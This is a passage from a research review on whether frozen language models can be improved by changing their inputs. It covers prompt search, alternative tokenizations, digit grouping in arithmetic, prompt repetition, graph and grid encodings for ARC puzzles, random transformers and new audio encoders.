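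Adding questions reduces the noise, but on AIME it also reduced the real differences between prompts, since a prompt that helped with one problem often hurt on another. So Gao and colleagues kept only the two problems on which the candidate prompts differed most. The resulting prompt raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME to 54.0% and also helped a larger Qwen model. The prompt contained an instruction to write down unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, so it seems to have elicited a way of working that the model already had.

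The choice of problems mattered a lot. Another pair gave 50.1%, and training on single problems gave 47.8% and 45.0%. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair raised accuracy by little more than one point. On IFBench, where the same instructions tend to help with most questions, fewer examples gave worse results. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which analyzes about 20,000 records from prompt searches, likewise finds that the value of an edit depends on the benchmark and that gains often fail to transfer.

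### Searching for text and training weights

Gradient descent uses one forward and one backward pass to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Tokens, however, cannot be changed by small amounts. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 neighbors that differ in one token, and there are about 10⁹⁰ such prompts in all. A search can use gradients on the embeddings to pick promising swaps, but it still has to test them. Many searches use only scores, which are slow to compute. Even with only two answers per question, Gao and colleagues needed about 1,400 seconds to score the candidates at each step.

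Text search, however, can use a language model to propose prompts. Because the model can already interpret instructions, it can skip nearly all of the 10⁹⁰ strings. This helps explain how two examples can be enough, and why prompt search has sometimes beaten reinforcement learning on the weights. The advantage shrinks when no instruction in ordinary language describes the needed behavior. Soft prompts can be optimized by gradient descent, but gradient descent can miss a soft prompt that a formula supplies, as Hsu and Lai found with random networks.

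### Measurements that would separate existence from search

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the set of outputs a model can reach from a given text with a prompt of at most k tokens. There are too many prompts to try them all, so *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates such sets from samples, with statistical guarantees. It finds that current language and image models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks", but a sample can miss a rare prompt that works. Also, a prompt that produces one chosen output does not necessarily help the model answer many new questions correctly.

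A better test would give a large trained model steadily increasing amounts of material that its training could not have covered, such as invented facts and unfamiliar rules. For facts, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) already defines a measure for weights, the largest set of facts that a model can learn to reproduce without a mistake. Researchers could find the shortest prompt that lets a frozen model reproduce the same set. For rules, they could search for the best prompt and train a small weight change, using the same examples and computing time for each, then compare the two on new cases.

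They would also need to know how good their search is. They could test it by writing a prompt that works, hiding it from the search program, and seeing whether the program finds another that works as well. If it often fails, its failures on other tasks are weak evidence that no prompt exists. If it nearly always succeeds, but finds nothing for larger tasks that the model can do after a small weight change, then probably no text prompt would get the frozen model to do them.

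## Text encodings that improve a frozen model

Changing the tokenization can sometimes show whether a model lacks an ability or only needs a different input. A program can split the same text into different tokens without changing a letter, so the new input adds no examples, hints or instructions. If a frozen model then does much better, it already had the ability, and the original encoding was the problem.

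### Reading familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes, each of which can hold one English letter, and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to any text it encodes, so the same text always becomes the same tokens. But the vocabulary usually allows other ways to split the text. The word "cat" might normally be a single token, but it could also be split into "c" and "at", or into three single letters. Training normally uses only the standard split.

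In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models nonstandard tokenizations of the text in 20 benchmarks, including exams, reading tests and math problems. They either split the standard tokens further at random or cut the text into single characters. All three models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained to answer requests after their initial training on raw text. The table gives the average share of its usual performance that each model kept.

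| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The effect varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When the text was split into single characters, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.2 to 44.2, while Qwen's score on DROP, a test of reasoning about passages, did not fall. In general, the models scored lower the more finely the text was split. But nobody had trained them on such sequences, so to score as well as they did, they must have learned a good deal about how their tokens are spelled.

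Base models, which have had only the initial training, respond to the same inputs with near-gibberish. Given a request for a recipe split into single-character tokens, one began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear". At most about a third of the words the base models wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words.

The base models could still read the input. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama models to repeat an oddly tokenized word and correct any typos, the base model got 90.8% right and the tuned model 92.0%. When asked to pick the misspelling from a misspelled word in standard tokens and a correctly spelled word in odd tokens, the base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Both seem to treat odd tokens as bad spelling. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it misspells too, whereas a tuned model has learned to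 reply fluently however the request looks.

Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama base model in several ways to find out which part of instruction tuning matters. After the usual training, 79% of the words in its replies to input split into single characters were common English words. This fell to 7% when they removed the formatting that separates the request from the reply. It was 18% when they kept the formatting but replaced the requests and replies with ordinary text split in two. The model needed to learn that a reply is a separate turn and doesn't have to resemble the request. So changing the weights made these inputs usable, although the training contained no unusual tokenizations.

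### Differences between languages

The results above are for English, and tolerance is weaker in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. With random tokenization, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its usual accuracy, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. In Zheng and colleagues' English tests, the same Llama model lost about 12%. Accuracy tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

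Unusual tokenizations are normally longer than standard ones, and the extra length alone might explain the losses. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi selected unusual tokenizations nearly the same length as the standard ones. Accuracy on a set of science questions still fell in almost every language, from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, though it hardly changed in English or Chinese. The average drop was only about three points, so length probably accounts for part of the loss.

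Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to fix the problem by changing the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA on 1,116 English questions, each presented in 30 versions with varied tokenizations. Across all the languages, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with standard tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The relative loss from random tokenization stayed almost the same, at 8.6% compared with 8.5% before, although they call the fine-tuning an effective remedy. Training on 30 identical copies in standard tokens also produced most of the gain, so the model seems to have benefited mainly from practice on the questions.

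### Cutting long numbers in the right places

If a model can read unfamiliar tokens, some of them may suit a task better than the standard ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four tasks with the frozen Llama-3.1-8B. In three of them, they split the input into single characters, and the model had to count how often a letter appears in a word, find words whose initials spell a given string such as "isman", or choose which of four descriptions fits a piece of code. In the fourth, adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, they changed only how the digits were grouped.

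| Task | Standard tokens | Alternative tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting letters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Acronyms | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Describing code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Arithmetic | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic result is the largest and the easiest to explain. Llama's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end. Zheng and colleagues split from the right instead, as people do when adding commas. One of their addition problems is 8492079913 + 4877278482, whose answer is 13369358395.

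| Number | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8492079913 | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| 4877278482 | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| 13369358395 | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, the groups in every number line up as ones, thousands, millions and billions, so each group of the answer depends only on the two matching groups and any carry. The last groups give 913 + 482 = 1,395, so the answer ends in 395 and 1 carries over. The next groups give 79 + 278 + 1 = 358, then 492 + 877 = 1,369, which leaves 369 and carries 1, and the first groups give 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

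Cuts from the left do not line up, because the answer has eleven digits and the numbers being added have ten. The groups 849 and 487 count tens of millions, while 133, the group below them, counts hundreds of millions. Adding 849 and 487 gives 1,336, which is one digit too long for a token, so the 6 moves into the next token. There it joins the first two digits of 935 (207 + 727 + a carried 1). To write 693, the model has to combine digits from two column sums. If the answer also had ten digits, the cuts from the left would line up just as well.

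The encoder behind this gain only groups digits in threes and does no addition. Since the weights and the digits are the same in both conditions, an inability to add cannot explain all of the model's failures with standard tokens.

Users cannot normally choose a model's tokens, but they can change how it splits a number into tokens by adding commas. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) used commas to make OpenAI's March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

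*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) notes that numbers with commas every three digits are common in training text, while other conventions, such as apostrophes, are much rarer. But familiarity alone probably doesn't explain why commas help, because GPT-3.5 did about as well when Singh and Strouse wrote 8302080 as 8#302#080. They also tested whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more room to compute. Separators that grouped the digits from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

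GPT-3.5's errors fit the alignment explanation. When numbers were split into tokens from the left, the model did nearly as well as with commas if the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer, it got only 8.25% right. In nearly all of those failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 6 that has to move into the next token. The number of carries in a problem made no clear difference.

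GPT-3.5 could also re-encode the numbers itself. When the examples in the prompt repeated the problem with commas before solving it, the model did the same and was nearly as accurate as when the user supplied the commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less, so the full gain depended on rewriting the problem too. The loss of accuracy without commas was smaller in a later version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model.

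Developers can remove the problem by giving every digit its own token, as Google did in PaLM and Meta did in its first two Llama models. Numbers then take up more tokens, and the model has to learn arithmetic in that form during training. A proper comparison of the schemes would require training the same architecture on the same data with each one, which Singh and Strouse considered too expensive for academic researchers. But on the sums they tested, GPT-4 made so few errors with commas that a new tokenizer could hardly have done much better.

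### Spelling and byte-level models

Splitting text into single characters is less reliable than regrouping digits. Zheng and colleagues designed their letter tasks to depend on spelling, but their 20 benchmarks also included CUTE, an existing test of how well models understand what their tokens are made of. *StochasTok* (2025) gives two examples from CUTE: deleting every "e" from "there" to get "thr", and adding a "b" after every "e" to get "thebreb". On CUTE, single characters lowered Llama's score from 68.0 to 52.7 and Qwen's from 70.0 to 61.2. Some CUTE questions concern whole words and their meanings, so these totals may hide gains on the letter questions. Even so, splitting text into characters does not improve a frozen model's answers to questions about letters in general.

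The corresponding change to the model is to train it on bytes. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, by cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and then training all the remaining weights on bytes. This took about 1,430 GPU-hours, not counting generating the training data.

Before this training, the model was very bad at predicting text one byte at a time. For English, its error was 4.43 bits per byte, compared with 0.59 for the original model with its usual tokens. But the error fell to 0.58 within the first 100 training steps, which suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. Chinese took much longer. A common Chinese character takes three bytes, and the original model had almost never been trained on Chinese characters in that form.

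Zhang and colleagues then compared the original model and the byte model on CUTE, with and without letting the models write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, standard tokens | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| Retrained, bytes | 84.0% | 91.2% |

Retraining improved immediate answers by almost nine points, but the original model improved more when it reasoned before answering, with no change to its weights. To solve a spelling problem, a reasoning model can first break the word into letters, much as GPT-3.5 rewrote numbers with commas. This takes hundreds or thousands of tokens per question, while the byte model receives the letters as input.

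The byte model also writes Chinese about a quarter as fast as the original on the same hardware, and it lost some of the original's information about Chinese characters. When Zhang and colleagues tested which of four characters sounded the same as a given one, accuracy without reasoning fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, and reasoning did not restore the lost information.

Some of the benefit credited to bytes may come from the additional training. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte version of the open model Olmo 3. The byte version's training data included a small share of exercises like those in CUTE. The original model scored 56.9 on CUTE, a copy that kept its old tokens but was trained on the same new data scored 72.9, and the byte version scored 78.6. Training on the new data therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the improvement.

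Bytes have a larger advantage when developers train a model on them from the start. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and ordinary models from scratch. At three billion weights, the byte model scored 99.9% on CUTE and the ordinary one scored 80.8%. But bytes make every text several times longer, and with equal training computation, the ordinary models predicted text better. For someone who already has a trained model and an occasional spelling question, letting the model reason before it answers takes much less computation than either kind of retraining.

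### Repeating the prompt

Word order can also put information where a model makes poor use of it. In most language models, each position can attend only to earlier positions. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options before the question, the model computes the vectors for the options without any information about the question and cannot revise them afterward. The position that produces the answer can attend to the whole prompt, but it has to compare the question with those option vectors.

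The remedy is to write the whole prompt twice. The first copy then comes before every word of the second, so the model can use the whole prompt when it processes each of those words. The repetition adds no information and leaves the weights unchanged.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used seven benchmarks and ran three of them twice, once with the question first and once with the options first, for 70 tests in all. When the models did not use reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 tests and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for statistical significance was lenient, but chance would produce only about seven significant differences in 70 tests, roughly half of them losses.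 As the explanation predicts, the gains on multiple-choice questions were larger when the options came first.

The strongest result came from a task designed to show the effect. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, so the model processes all the names before it reaches the question. Repeating the prompt lets the model use the question and the complete list as it processes each name in the second copy. This raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, from 21.33% to 97.33%.

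When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped significantly in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, which already provides a second copy. Repeating the prompt in the input is faster, because a model can process input tokens in parallel but must write its own one at a time.

An older study, *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), found a benefit even when models reasoned step by step. The researchers added "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question to prompts for two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and the older text-davinci-003. For text-davinci-003, average accuracy on seven sets of arithmetic problems rose by 3.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.2 points with it. ChatGPT improved in 71% of the comparisons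 and got worse in some others. Accuracy was highest with two or three readings and fell with more.

Repeating only part of the prompt gave much weaker results. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, gave five models questions about passages and repeated the question three or five times. Accuracy rose by up to six points in some cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 500 questions per dataset, a real gain of two or three points could easily have gone undetected. The passage, which made up most of the prompt, was not repeated.

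Shaier and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could use it while processing every word of the passage. If the explanation from attention is right, this should have provided much of the benefit of a second copy, but accuracy was about the same as with the question only at the end. Perhaps a model can find a fact in a short passage without having processed the passage in light of the question. Most models also already scored above 90% on one of the three datasets, which left little room for improvement.

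Repetition may also help by giving the model more room to compute. Leviathan and colleagues tested this by padding prompts with periods until they were as long as the repeated ones, and accuracy did not improve. Newer models may differ. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition math problems immediately, adding a string of irrelevant numbers before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. In such models, a repeated prompt may help partly because it is longer, so a gain from repetition is weaker evidence that the original word order caused the errors.

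### Letting attention run both ways

A developer could instead change the model so that attention within the prompt runs in both directions. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether this would solve the same problem. It tested 21 left-to-right models on reading tests with a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last, which was barely better than with no passage at all.

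Ok and Lee found evidence against two simpler explanations. The models could still recite the options accurately after the passage, so they still had access to them. Giving the models up to five solved examples in the unfavorable order raised accuracy by only about three points, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the format was not the main problem.

The gap between the two orders was only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose models process the prompt with two-way attention, and almost zero in BERT and similar models. This supports the explanation, but these models are older and differ from the other 21 in many ways besides attention. A model that gets little from the passage in either order will also show a small gap. To test the mechanism more directly, Ok and Lee blocked only the attention from the options to the passage in the left-to-right models, with the passage first, and accuracy fell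 from 69.3% to 42.5%.

They also compared two ways of repairing the unfavorable order without training. The first repeated the options after the passage. The second edited the model's internal state by recording the vectors the model computed for the options in a run on the favorable order and copying them into the middle and later layers of a run on the unfavorable order.

| Prompt or intervention | Average accuracy |
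| --- | --- |
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| Question, options, passage, with the options repeated | 62.8% |
| Question, options, passage, with copied option vectors | 60.5% |

Repeating the options did slightly better than editing the model's internals, and putting the passage first did better than both. When the user controls the prompt and one order is clearly best, two-way attention seems unnecessary. Step-by-step reasoning also cut the gap between the two orders from 14.7 points to 7.5, which is consistent with the small effect of prompt repetition on models that reason.

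Retraining for two-way attention has had mixed results. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) reports that a left-to-right model can learn to use two-way attention over its prompt with a few hours of fine-tuning. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), models trained with both kinds of attention usually scored more than one percentage point higher when they read the prompt in both directions. But *Project Ariadne* (2026), which trained models to plan chemical synthesis, found no overall benefit, and its larger left-to-right model did better on most measures.

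Repeating the input can make up for a difference in architecture. Recurrent models keep only a limited summary of what they have read, so they often lose details that a transformer could look up. *Just read twice* (2024) repeated the context for several recurrent models and improved their accuracy on recall tasks by an average of 11 points. With repetition, a recurrent architecture called Based did better on average than transformers that read the context once, though repetition could help the transformers too. For labeling the words of a text, *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) argues that a left-to-right model needs fine-tuning before it can benefit fully from the extra copies.

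## When the encoder does the work

Grouping digits in threes nearly doubled Llama's accuracy at addition without doing any of the addition. With other encoders, it is harder to tell how much of the task the encoder has done. A program that turns a picture of a maze into text could list the walls, the open moves from every square, or the shortest way out. Any of these might help a frozen model, but if the text includes the shortest way out, the model only has to copy it.

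One way to tell such cases apart is to check whether the encoder has access to the question. If it doesn't, it can't aim at one answer, although it can still prepare answers to every likely question when there are only a few. A second check is to compare the computation the encoder uses with the computation needed to solve the problem. This should include the work of designing the encoder, because someone who has studied the task can build much of a solution into a fast program. A third check is to give the new encoding to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the encoding has removed most of the difficulty, and we learn little about the strong model from its success. But the difficulty may only have been in reading the problem, so this check should be used with the other two.

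### Graphs written as text

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, like people joined by friendships. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) compared nine encoders that write graphs as text for PaLM 62B, a frozen Google model. None of the encoders receives the question. The adjacency encoder lists the edges as pairs of numbers, such as (0, 1) and (0, 2). The incident encoder lists each node's neighbors, as in "Node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 2". Others use names and sentences, as in "James and Robert are friends".

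When asked which nodes are connected to a given node, PaLM was right 19.8% of the time with the adjacency encoding and 53.8% with the incident encoding. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the incident encoding helps because it puts the relevant facts close together. For this question, each line of the incident text is also already the answer for one node. The encoder works out the answer for every node in advance, which takes little computation because the question is easy.

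Counting a node's neighbors gives a cleaner comparison. With worked examples in the prompt, PaLM answered 75.0% correctly with the incident encoding, 71.2% with adjacency and 14.6% with the friendship sentences. The incident encoding sorts the edges by node, which does part of the counting in advance, but it scored only four points higher than adjacency. Adjacency and the friendship sentences both list the edges one by one, so work done in advance doesn't explain the 57-point difference between them. Fatemi and colleagues think numbered nodes help when the answer is also a number.

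Rewording the question can also affect accuracy. The smallest PaLM 2 model's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 60.8% when the question was whether two people were friends instead of whether two nodes were connected. PaLM 62B's rose only from 46.6% to 47.8%. Always answering "no" would have scored about 54%, so both models did poorly with either wording.

Later studies also found that layout matters. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tested models with up to 120 billion weights and found that accuracy generally fell when the first ends of all the edges were written in one row and the second ends in another, perhaps because this puts the two ends of an edge far apart. In *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026), grouping neighbors by node usually reduced errors, although Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with a plain edge list under one prompting method.

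### Grids as images and as numbers

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most AI evaluations give the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each color. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 fairly easy puzzles of this kind, both as colored grids and as rows of digits.

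| Model | Grids as digits | Grids as images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |

People who received the images solved 73%. The encoder that writes the digits converts one cell at a time, so it can't find a rule. The models could therefore do much of the reasoning themselves, but they had trouble reading the images. For example, they often misjudged the size of the grid. When o3 could run Python code, its accuracy on images rose to 29.2%. With Python, the models often used image-processing software, which amounts to re-encoding the picture for themselves.

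Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule. With images, the models often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong output grid. With digits, they more often relied on patterns the puzzle's designers hadn't intended. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom shapes, but Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by the digit that stood for their color, and removed the first two. This rule fits the examples but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. Digits have an order that colors lack, so the encoding added a false clue. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on digits overstates the models' grasp of the concepts and accuracy on images understates it.

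A developer could change the model instead. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) trains a vision model on 400 puzzles and tests it on new ones.

### Separating perception from reasoning

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a model as the encoder. The model first describes each image in a puzzle without seeing the others. It then receives all the images with their descriptions and solves the puzzle. Finding the puzzle's rule requires comparing images, so the descriptions can't contain it. Describing the images first raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC. On Bongard-LOGO, where the solver must find what one set of drawings shares and another lacks, accuracy rose from 62% to 73%.

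The researchers tested a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, on ACRE, whose puzzles ask whether certain objects will make a panel light up. It got 22% right without descriptions, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o, which scored 93% alone. GPT-4o described one image at a time, so LLaVA must have done the inference, and its main difficulty had been recognizing the objects. Had GPT-4o seen all the images together, scores this close would have made us suspect that the encoder had solved the puzzles.

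Gains from a model's own descriptions can have causes other than better perception. Writing the descriptions gives the model more computation, and the instructions specify which kinds of features to describe, which hints at what matters. Wang and colleagues' claim that any gain must come from better perception is therefore a little too strong.

They also read the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to its earliest mistake, which was a misread image in about 80% of cases. However, a misreading can hide a reasoning error that would have come next. On 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions cut misreading failures from 39 to 24, but reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13, so only about half of the improvement in perception turned into correct answers.

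*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models such as GPT-6 Astra on interactive spatial puzzles and attributes 57.1% of failures to misreading the screenshot. These include 35 of the 63 failures on tasks that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object. Nobody knows how many of those 35 tasks the models would have solved if they had read the screenshot correctly.

*When Depth Lies* (2026) tested three models on scenes with mirrors, including simple questions about whether and where an object was and harder ones about reaching it or choosing an action. The models got between 41% and 57% of the harder questions wrong even when they had answered the linked simple questions correctly, compared with 59% to 66% when they had missed at least one. So correct perception helps, but much of the difficulty in this test comes from something else.

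### An encoder that guesses the goal

The newest version of ARC, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and loses points for unnecessary actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes an encoder for these games that has no learned weights and takes about 40 milliseconds per frame. It lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as how many steps apart they are, and estimates what each object is for. One line of its output identifies a blue and orange square as the player with 80% confidence and suggests pressing an arrow key to check.

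Banwait compared nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games, scoring each on a 28-point scale for how well it conveyed facts such as the player, the goal, the hazards and a winning plan. A cell-by-cell listing scored 3, a version with computed relations scored 15, one with guessed roles scored 20, and one with both relations and roles scored 25.

This encoder is fast and runs without access to the model's later queries, but it does part of the task. It runs a path search and names the likely player and goal. Discovering these is meant to be part of playing the game, and the scale awards points for it. The guesses also depend on rules of thumb that Banwait developed on those two games. On 23 other games, the encoder found the player in 6 of the 14 that use a keyboard and the move counter in 10 of 20. Only 7 of the 29 objects it marked as clickable handles responded to a click.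 Its geometric facts stayed correct, because the program computes them directly from the grid.

In another experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up all its actions on a level when it had only screenshots. After receiving a briefing that explained the objects and the rules, it finished the level in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along. That may be true, but the game tests whether a player can discover the rules, so explaining them in a briefing completes most of the task.

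Banwait also gave Gemini the first level of the same game as 4,096 numbers, and it failed after 200 to 300 actions. With an image of the same board, it needed 12 to 24 actions. In contrast, o3, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with digits than with images. Banwait ran only one trial, but the contrast suggests that neither form is always better. The better choice probably depends on the model and on the size of the grid, which in ordinary ARC puzzles has at most 900 cells.

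Over whole games, the encoder's advantage was much smaller. Banwait's agent scored 63.5% on the 25 public games with the encoder's briefing and map, and 59.4% without them, in one run each. In both runs, the agent could analyze the grid with Python code it wrote, which may have made much of the encoder's help unnecessary.

### Easy questions about pictures

Some questions require little beyond reading the picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer a question and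 its close variants correctly on every try.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. This share partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They started with questions that at least one of five models had missed and kept those where a failure would surprise people, so the share doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary pictures.

Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A model can get around its tokenizer by spelling a word out, because it has learned how its tokens are spelled. If a detail of a picture is missing from the vectors the model receives, writing more text can't restore it. Missing details can't be the whole explanation, because the best models, when given several tries, succeeded at least once in every group of related questions, so the details seem to reach them, but not reliably.

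An encoder could help a model answer the mug question by describing each mug and noting whether it steams. Even a very weak model could then count the ones without steam. But the encoder would have done the visual recognition that the question was meant to test, so the result would be almost no evidence of how well the frozen model interprets images.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

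A frozen model contributes least when its weights are random, so random models are a useful extreme case for seeing what can be done with a learned encoding. Hsu and Lai's theorem covers prompts for a single random attention layer. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) experimented with two-layer transformers. They left the interior of each network random and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings (which encode each token's position), and the output layer (which converts the final vector into predictions).

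The experiments covered four tasks. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In the retrieval task, it reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then gives the value that followed a certain marker. The other two tasks are adding ten-digit numbers, written with their digits in reverse order, and deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced. With all three sets of vectors trained, the random transformers scored 100% on every task. A fully trained LSTM scored only 53% on the ten-digit additions.

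Zhong and Andreas then trained the parts separately.

| Task | Input embeddings only | Output layer only | Token embeddings and output layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition | 1.2% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 17.7% | 98.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 48.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 100% |

Of these, only training the input embeddings is purely a change of input, and it was enough for three of the four tasks. In modular addition, it got the network to memorize 68.3% of the training examples but not to add new pairs.

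The random layers have to combine the tokens, because the embedding table converts each token without access to the others and so can't add two numbers or match a parenthesis with its partner. Zhong and Andreas attribute this success to what they call subspace selection. Each vector in these networks has 1,024 entries, but the trained embeddings keep the vectors close to a few directions, where the random layers happen to compute the right function. In modular addition, the embeddings of the numbers form circles, so adding numbers becomes like adding angles on a clock face. Fully trained networks use similar circles.

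This requires a wide network. With 16 entries per vector, the random transformers scored 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained ones of the same size scored 97.2%. In another experiment, random transformers had to imitate other small transformers, and their error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 to 32.

Random transformers also did badly when the task required storing many facts. Given 262,144 arbitrary key-value pairs, a random transformer memorized 4.5%, while a fully trained one memorized 80.5%. The random transformer stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter and the fully trained one stored 2.88, so having fewer parameters to train explains only part of the difference. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The random transformer's sentences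 were mostly grammatical, but its stories made little sense.

### New encoders for frozen models

Developers often adapt a frozen language model to handle sound by attaching an audio encoder, a network that turns a recording into vectors. A small trained connector converts those vectors into ones the model can take in place of tokens. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better audio encoder would improve such a system. Its frozen model has two billion weights and matches recordings with written captions.

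Researchers tried an encoder called Dasheng in a frozen model. In an earlier comparison of sound retrieval, Dasheng had beaten a relative of the model's existing encoder by 55.8 to 46.5. In the frozen model it did worse than the existing encoder, with the correct caption among the top ten for 46.9% of recordings, compared with 63.1%. The frozen layers may be unable to use Dasheng's output, since the existing encoder's developers had trained it to feed a language model. But the existing encoder is also about seven times as large as Dasheng, so the experiment can't show how much each advantage contributed.

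Tonmoy and colleagues then added small trained adapters inside every layer, which raised the share of correct matches by 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The adapters contain 44.2 million trained numbers and the connector 16.4 million, so some of the gain may come from having more trained numbers. For thermal images, which enter through the model's existing vision encoder, adapters raised the score from 22.4% to 78.5%. The adapters run only on the new kind of input, so the model's outputs for text and ordinary images don't change.

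*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports training speech recognition models on 50 languages with little recorded speech, using at most 1,000 clips of each. One of the models, Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, has an audio encoder and a decoder, which is a language model that writes the transcript. Before this training, it got 60.9% of characters wrong. Naming the language in the prompt reduced this to 51.5%, mainly by getting the model to use the right script. Training only the encoder reduced it to 19.6%, compared with 21.0% for training only the decoder and 18.2% for training the whole model.

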